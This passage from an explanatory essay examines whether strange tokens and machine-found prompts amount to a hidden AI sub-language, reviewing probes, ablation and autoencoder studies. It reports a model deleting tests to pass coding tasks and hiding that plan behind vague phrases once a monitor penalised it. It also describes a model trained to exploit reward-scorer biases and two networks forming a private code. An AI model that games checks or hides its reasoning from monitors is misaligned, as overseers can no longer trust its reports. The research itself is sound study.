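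If this result holds up, o3 treats its own odd words as filler, which fits the idea that they are leftovers better than the idea that they are shorthand. But there were only a handful of trials, and the words appeared in a user's message. They could have a different effect inside the model's own reasoning, where reinforcement learning acted on them. A better test would replace the words in the model's reasoning, across several hundred transcripts, and measure how often the final answer changed.

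### Bursts of rare tokens

Washbourne and colleagues found that ZAYA1-8B sometimes interrupted its reasoning with a seemingly random token, such as a Chinese character or an unused placeholder from the vocabulary, and then mostly continued as if the token weren't there. In one example, a single Chinese character appeared in the middle of a sentence about whether a pair of outer parentheses "might not be needed".

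At these points, the most probable next token was a sensible continuation, often just "the". The three most probable tokens typically had a combined probability of about 0.7, which left about 0.3 for the other 262,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. Each rare token was extremely improbable, but there were so many that the model apparently picked one occasionally. This happened more often when the model was unsure how to continue, perhaps because the problem was hard.

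The researchers then tried *min-p sampling*, which excludes any token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the most probable token's. With a fraction of 0.00001, the share of responses flagged for gibberish fell from 19.9% to 0.1% in the most degraded version of the model they tested.

That fall is less informative than it looks, because at a typical burst min-p sampling removes every token that the flag could catch. The flag applied only to rare tokens with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less, which is at least e² times lower than an even spread over the vocabulary would give. If the top three tokens have a combined probability of 0.7, the most likely one has at least 0.23, so min-p sampling excludes every token below 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. The fall shows that the fix works, but the better evidence for a sampling accident is that sensible alternatives were available and the following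 text made so little use of the odd token.

Washbourne and colleagues report that the bursts of rare tokens, even if accidental at first, were probably reinforced when they appeared in successful attempts, as expected from the scoring rule. To discourage repetition, they withheld the reward from an attempt, even if its answer was correct, when any part of it was so repetitive that it compressed to less than 5% of its original size. The method for detecting rare-token bursts wasn't precise enough to use in this way.

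Sampling accidents alone can't explain o3's repeated words. If "disclaim" had a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ at every step, it would essentially never appear ten times in a row. After the first few repetitions, the model must have given the word a high probability. Here q is large, whereas ZAYA1-8B usually recovered at once.

How a company hosts a model can also affect how legible its text is. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated a test of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and changed only the company that ran the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30. No response scored above 5, whereas 29.4% scored above 7 in the original test. Both companies apparently stored the model's weights as 8-bit numbers, so that setting doesn't explain the difference. Some of the illegible text in the original test probably came from the hosting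 rather than from anything R1 had learned.

### Reward reached this text

Even if further tests showed that "watchers" or "disclaim" had a precise function in o3's reasoning, this would not be evidence of a sub-language on inputs that training never rewarded. During reinforcement learning, o3 repeatedly generated this kind of text, and the training process scored the answers that followed and adjusted how the model responded to it. A page of "disclaim" and "illusions" may therefore be close to o3's training data, even though it looks strange to a person.

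Rewards can teach a model to use a phrase as a cue for an action. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* discusses an OpenAI experiment in which a model could cheat on programming tasks by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalised it for mentioning this plan, the model began to write a long attempt at the real problem, followed by a vague phrase such as "test adapted to behavior", and then deleted the tests. The post suggests that training taught the model to delete the tests after writing such phrases. If so, it learned this because attempts that included both the phrase and the deletion were rewarded.

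Training never rewarded a string like "pharvo tirrel lumq" in this way. Odd words in reasoning show that a model can acquire new uses for words under the right training, but not that such uses arise where training never encouraged them.

Conversations between two copies of a model are closer to the unrewarded case, since developers mostly train chat models to respond to people. Each copy's output becomes the other's input, with no human to change the subject. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes open-ended conversations like this, which usually turned to consciousness and often ended in expressions of gratitude and spiritual themes.

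Conversations can converge like this without a strong preference for the theme. If each reply has a 5% chance of moving a conversation onto a theme and a 1% chance of moving it off again, about 70% of conversations will be on that theme after 30 replies. The themes were also familiar and mostly in ordinary language, so the drift fits inherited structure better than a private vocabulary.

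## Measurements inside the network

A model can reach the same answer to two prompts through the same internal steps or different ones, and the answer alone doesn't show which. If machine-found prompts formed a sub-language, the network might process them with separate mechanisms, whereas if their effects are inherited from ordinary language, it should mostly use the mechanisms it learned from ordinary text. Researchers have looked for this difference in the network's activations.

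### Evidence for a separate pathway

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared how two language models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, process three kinds of prompt for retrieving facts. The first kind was written by people. To ask which continent a place is in, a person might write its name followed by "belongs to the continent of". The second kind was found by automatic search, which showed that "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better. The third kind was continuous prompts, whose embeddings match no real tokens. OPT-1.3b's average accuracy was 28.8% with the human prompts, 46.1% with the machine-found prompts and 58.0% with the continuous prompts.

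Each layer of a transformer contains thousands of feed-forward units, and a unit is active when its value is above zero. The researchers measured how much the active units for two prompts overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 33 to 66 for prompts of the same kind and 13 to 26 for prompts of different kinds. They concluded that the models had accidentally developed a distinct pathway for unnatural language.

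They also looked for units that influenced the output and were often active for one kind of prompt but rarely for the other two. They then listed the words in Wikipedia text that activated these units most. In OPT-350m, the units typical of human prompts responded to words such as "really" and "noticed", while those typical of machine-found prompts responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json".

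Only four units in each model met these conditions for machine-found prompts, but looser conditions gave similar results. The word lists are also noisy. One of the top strings for continuous prompts in OPT-1.3b was "leilan", which resembles the glitch token that GPT-3 associated with a goddess.

Low overlap in active units is weak evidence for a separate pathway, because any large difference in style might produce it. Prompts in French or telegram style might also share few active units with ordinary English ones, and without that comparison we can't tell whether 13 to 26 is unusual. The overlap also may not involve the units that determine the answer. When Kervadec and colleagues paired human prompts with machine-found ones in OPT-1.3b, the correlation between sharing active units and giving the same answers was only 0.13.

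The effect depends on training. The same search on three untrained copies of OPT-1.3b found prompts that scored 0% in nearly all cases. Inherited structure would explain this result, but so would a special pathway that arose as a side effect of training.

### What a probe can tell apart

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a network's activations. In their later study, Melamed and colleagues trained probes to distinguish machine-found prompts from the plain prompts they imitated, in 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. At each layer, they recorded the activations at the prompt's last token and ranked them by how much their averages differed between the two kinds of prompt. Probes given only the few top-ranked activations were still highly accurate.

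Probes that use many activations often overfit. With 2,000 activations and 1,000 prompts, a linear classifier can almost always separate two randomly chosen groups, at least on the prompts it trained on. If a probe succeeds with only a few activations, the difference between the groups is probably real.

But a difference in a network's activations may not affect its later computation. Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, one for the subject of the text and one for how unusual the text looks. A plain request about soil produces (3, 1), and its machine-found counterpart produces (3, −1). A probe that reads the second number will always distinguish them, but if the next layer uses only the first number, it treats the two prompts identically. There will almost always be some difference to find, because transformers rarely give two prompts the same activations.

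The probes may also have simply detected odd punctuation. They used the activations at the last token, and many machine-found prompts end in unusual sequences, such as a question mark, a closing bracket and a full stop in a row. A probe could learn to recognise these endings without detecting anything about how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

For comparison, the researchers trained probes to distinguish plain prompts from other plain prompts, and plain prompts from random ones. Accuracy was close to chance in both cases. The paper's main text describes the random prompts only as "randomly generated", which could mean strings of random tokens or readable text chosen at random. Strings of random tokens should be at least as easy to recognise as machine-found prompts, so near-chance accuracy on them would cast doubt on the method. Near-chance accuracy would be expected for readable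 text, but then the comparison doesn't show whether the probes for machine-found prompts detected a mark of the search or just odd text. Probes that compared machine-found prompts with shuffled versions of the plain ones would be more informative.

### Switching activations off

*Ablation* removes an activation and measures the damage to test whether the network uses it. If machine-found prompts had their own pathway, switching off part of it should weaken their effect and leave plain prompts mostly intact. Melamed and colleagues set the most distinctive activations to zero, one layer at a time, and compared the ten most probable next tokens. This did more damage than zeroing random activations, but in most layers it affected both kinds of prompt about equally. The difference was larger in the first and last layers of some models.

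This is better evidence than the probes' accuracy, and it counts against a separate pathway. It isn't decisive, because zero can be far from an activation's normal range. An activation that always lies between 39 and 41 carries little information about the prompt, but setting it to zero could still disrupt later computation. The ranking could favour such activations, because it used the raw difference between averages without adjusting for each activation's usual size. Some of the equal damage may therefore come from disrupting the model in general. Replacing each activation with its average value would be a gentler test.

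Nobody has reported the corresponding experiment of switching off the units in OPT. Kervadec and colleagues estimated the units' influence from slopes, which describe the effect of tiny changes.

### Decoding the layers

Researchers can also apply a model's output weights to the activations of an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, to get a probability for every token at that layer. Melamed and colleagues used this method to compare each plain prompt with its twin at every layer. In models trained to follow instructions, the two prompts' probabilities were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle ones and converged sharply in the last few. In models without that training, the probabilities tended to differ more from the early layers onward.

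The similarity at the end is expected, since the researchers kept only twins whose answers closely matched those of the plain prompts. The point at which the two become similar is more interesting, but the method is least reliable in the middle layers. The output weights were trained to decode only the final layer's activations, so an earlier layer might hold the same information for both prompts in a form those weights can't decode.

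To find which parts of their unreadable arithmetic problems Llama-3-8B-Instruct used, Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time and measured how far the model's final activations moved. Deleting tokens that also appeared in the original problem usually moved the activations further than deleting other tokens, so the model was giving more weight to the surviving keywords.

Next, the researchers compared the model's activations for a plain problem and its unreadable version as it read a plain-English question after each one. The activations became much more similar once the model reached the important words in the question. The researchers infer that the model works out how the keywords in the unreadable string fit together only when the question requires it. If so, the string has no fixed meaning, which is evidence against the idea that such strings form a sub-language.

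However, a simpler explanation is that both versions contain the same recent words at the tokens where the similarity rose. Those must be the question's own tokens, because a model of this kind processes text from left to right, so a later question can't change the activations at earlier tokens. The similarity might also rise after an unrelated passage, and a control with such a passage would show how much of the effect depends on the arithmetic problem. The published evidence is three example plots.

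They also decoded the middle layers for two scrambled problems. One had the keywords "twice geckos year before last sold Brandon He", and the decoded text began "brandon He sold he 86 sold twice", which is closer to the original, in which Brandon sold 86 geckos. In the other, "receives" came last in the scrambled version, but the decoded text ended with "receives a salary". The model may have been restoring the original order, but the decoded tokens are partly predictions of what comes next, and "a salary" is a likely continuation of "receives" whatever the original wording was.

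### Splitting activations into features

Single activations are often hard to interpret because each one responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a whole list of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ zᵢ · dᵢ

Each direction dᵢ is a *feature*, zᵢ is how strongly it is present, and b is a constant. No zᵢ can be negative. Training adjusts the dictionary to minimise

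‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors and the second favours short descriptions. Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

Suppose the activations are two numbers and the dictionary contains "sea" (1, 0), "bank" (0, 1) and "harbour" (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal 3 parts "sea" plus 4 parts "bank", or 5 parts "harbour". The second description has a smaller total (5 rather than 7), so the autoencoder tends to use it.

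Some features respond to strings that look like gibberish. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer and found features for Base64, an encoding that turns data into letters, digits and a few symbols ("sea" becomes "c2Vh"). A small autoencoder learned one Base64 feature, while a larger one learned three. Of these, one responded mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode readable text.

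An encoding can therefore have its own representation inside a network. But Base64 is common on web pages, so these strings are familiar inputs that the model was trained to predict. The features also identify only the type of string, not what each string means. Evidence for a sub-language might look similar, with features that respond to a family of odd strings and also distinguish its members in useful ways.

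### Dictionaries and unfamiliar inputs

A dictionary learned from ordinary text can describe unfamiliar activations only by using ordinary features. In the example above, suppose a strange string produces the activations (3, −4). Feature strengths cannot be negative, so the best description is 3 parts "sea", with an error of 4. A researcher who reads only the label would conclude that the string is about the sea, although the description misses most of what the network computed.

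In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training dictionaries on noise alone. They ran 1.3 million images of random pixels through a version of CLIP and trained an autoencoder on each layer's activations. To interpret each feature, they found the 16 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated it most. For a large share of the features they examined, the 16 photographs had similar labels. A smaller share passed a stricter test, in which adding the feature's direction to the activations for 32 unrelated photographs made the network give all 32 the feature's label.

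This suggests that noise moves the network's activations along some of the same directions as real photographs do, as we would expect from inherited structure. The evidence from labels is weaker than it looks, because similar photographs produce similar activations, so the 16 photographs that score highest along an arbitrary direction will often have something in common. Comparing the features with randomly chosen directions would show how much the noise contributed. The dictionaries also weren't very stable. Two sets trained with different random starts and settings shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% in the fifth and sixth, and 25% in later layers.

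The same study found that shuffling text activates more features, especially in a model's middle layers. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested this in a more controlled setting. They trained a small language model, letter by letter, on simple children's stories without spelling mistakes, and then trained an autoencoder on its activations for the same stories. They then added one typo to a growing share of the words. When every word contained a typo, the sixth layer used nearly 30% more distinct features than it did for clean text, and the autoencoder's error also rose.

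The researchers conclude that unfamiliar inputs make the model infer "spurious concepts", but the autoencoder had not been trained on misspelled words either. If the model represented misspelled words in a new but orderly way, the autoencoder would have no feature for it and would have to combine several others. The extra features could therefore come from the autoencoder rather than the model. The researchers report stable measurements across different random starts for the autoencoder, but that doesn't address the problem if every version was trained on clean text. A better test would be to train a second autoencoder on the same model's activations for misspelled text. If the extra features disappeared, the first autoencoder was probably the cause.

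Direct evidence shows that dictionaries can miss concepts in this way. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned, from invented documents, about biases in the systems that score a model's answers, and had also learned to exploit those biases. An autoencoder trained only on general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea of a biased scoring system.

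Even if the extra features are artefacts, a poor fit can help to measure how unfamiliar an input is. In the 2026 study, Suresh and colleagues combined two signs of a poor fit in one score:

‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the typical error on ordinary text and pᵢ is how often feature i is active there. A feature that is active half the time adds nothing, while one that is active 1% of the time has a weight of about 4.6. Misspelling half the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. The small model also learned more from training on high-scoring misspelled text than on low-scoring misspelled text, so the score measures something about what was new to the model. The score has no fixed maximum, unlike a classifier's confidence that two datasets differ.

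### Features that interfere

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by representing them as directions that are nearly at right angles. The drawback is *interference*, in which each active feature slightly changes the reading of the others.

Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in either the positive or negative direction. Suppose 50 features are active, each with strength 1. Their effects on the reading of an absent feature partly cancel, so they typically add up to only √50/64, or 0.11. If the network ignores readings below 0.3, this has no effect. But if somebody chooses 50 features that all raise the reading, the total is 50/64, or 0.78, and the network responds as if the absent feature were present.

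An odd input could do the same by accident if it weakly resembled many things at once. With 1,000 active features, the typical interference is √1000/64, or 0.49. Training also does little to prevent interference between features that never occur together in the training data, and an odd input can combine those features.

Two papers from 2025 connect superposition with adversarial examples. One of them, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describes experiments with toy models and with ResNet18, an image classifier. In the toy models, changing either the amount of superposition or how easy the models were to fool changed the other, so superposition is probably one cause of adversarial examples.

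*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers an explanation for why some adversarial examples fool several models. Correlations in the training data affect which features have overlapping directions, and the overlaps determine which alterations work. Models trained on similar data could therefore share some weaknesses. This account falls between the view that adversarial examples exploit useful patterns and the view that they exploit accidents, because the triggered feature is useful and learned from training, but the altered image triggers it through its overlap with other features.

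Interference might also explain some machine-found prompts, although these experiments didn't test any. Prompts that worked this way would probably fail most of the coherence tests. Replacing one token with a near-synonym could upset the balance of small effects, and joining two such prompts would create new interference instead of combining their meanings.

### Turning activations into text

Features need names, and somebody has to choose them. A *natural language autoencoder* writes a description directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study:

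1. The first copy receives a list of activations in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The second copy reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.

Training rewards the first copy according to the share of the variation in the activations that the second copy recovers. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained systems scored 0.6 to 0.8.

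This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model and added a penalty for moving too far from readable text. In some early runs without the initial training on summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the rebuilt activations kept improving. The two copies had apparently developed a private code. This is a clear case of networks using gibberish to carry information, although training had rewarded them for doing so.

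The finished systems' descriptions showed little sign of a hidden code. Paraphrasing them, reordering their points or translating them into French only slightly reduced the quality of the rebuilt activations. These changes resemble the substitution test, which ordinary language passes.

The descriptions can also predict what a model will do. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to fit "mouse", turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

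However, many of the specific claims in the descriptions were false, and their rate stayed about the same throughout training. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Removing a true claim usually made the rebuilt activations less accurate than removing a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

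These errors would be much harder to catch on gibberish. The researchers identified false claims by comparing descriptions with readable text, but "pharvo tirrel lumq" has no readable content to check a description against. A system trained mostly on ordinary text might describe the string's activations as a passage about the coast simply because it has learned to write plausible descriptions. The paper doesn't report a test on such strings. A sensible first experiment would give the system many random strings and check whether its descriptions rebuild their activations as well as they do for ordinary text. Removing "lighthouse" from a description and checking whether the model's answer changes would then test whether the description captured anything the model used.

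### A reward network that failed on unfamiliar images

Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, used several of these tools on networks that had clearly failed on unfamiliar inputs. The networks predicted rewards from pairs of consecutive frames in CoinRun, a computer game in which a character earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Fewer than 1% of the training examples had a reward, so always predicting the average would give a mean squared error of 0.92. The two main networks, trained for 15 and 40 passes through the data, had errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on new examples from the game.

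Filan then edited 16 scenes in which the character reached the coin and tried pairs of random images. The table shows the average predicted rewards.

| Input | 15 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original scenes | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved to the left | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin placed above the character, who jumps to it | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Two different noise images | 7.3 | 40.1 |
| The same noise image twice | 9.9 | 70.5 |

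The predictions for noise are the opposite of default behaviour. The optimal constant solution is the average reward, about 0.09, but the second network predicted up to seven times the highest reward in the game. Part of the reason may be the high contrast of the noise images, which may produce unusually strong activations. Filan drew pixel values from a wide normal distribution and clipped them to the range 0 to 1, so about 62% of them were exactly 0 or 1.

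Filan first searched for images that the 15-pass network would score highly. The search found mostly colourful patterns that changed from pink to cyan between the two frames, with average predictions of about 700. Plain pink followed by plain cyan didn't score highly, and scrambling the patterns' pixels reduced most predictions to between 2 and 18. The network was therefore responding to more than overall colour, but it wasn't clear from the pictures what else it was responding to.

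Next, Filan trained probes to estimate the distance between the character and the coin when both were visible. In the 15-pass network, the most accurate probe used an early layer and had an error of 0.86, compared with 1.83 for always guessing the average. The probe on the last hidden layer had an error of 1.82, so it found almost no information about distance just before the output.

A poor probe result doesn't prove that the information is missing, because the network might store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Filan examined this with simpler networks, including some that had to calculate the average distance between coloured dots. The dot networks needed the distances to do their task, but the best probe's error was still about half that of always guessing the average. These networks made sizeable errors on the task, which may explain part of this. Even so, a probe may find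 only a rough signal for information that a network uses.

Training one network on its own misleading images, labeled with zero reward, made it predict almost no reward for noise. This did not fix a different failure on unfamiliar inputs, as the network still predicted a reward of only 0.03 when the coin was above the character.

Filan concludes that the tools found failures but didn't explain what the networks were computing, and suggests that networks may not store understandable features as simple directions. A less drastic possibility is that these networks relied on features nobody tested. A rule such as "the character is on the ground beside the coin" would work in almost every ordinary scene and fail when the coin is overhead, but it would not explain a predicted reward of 70 for static.
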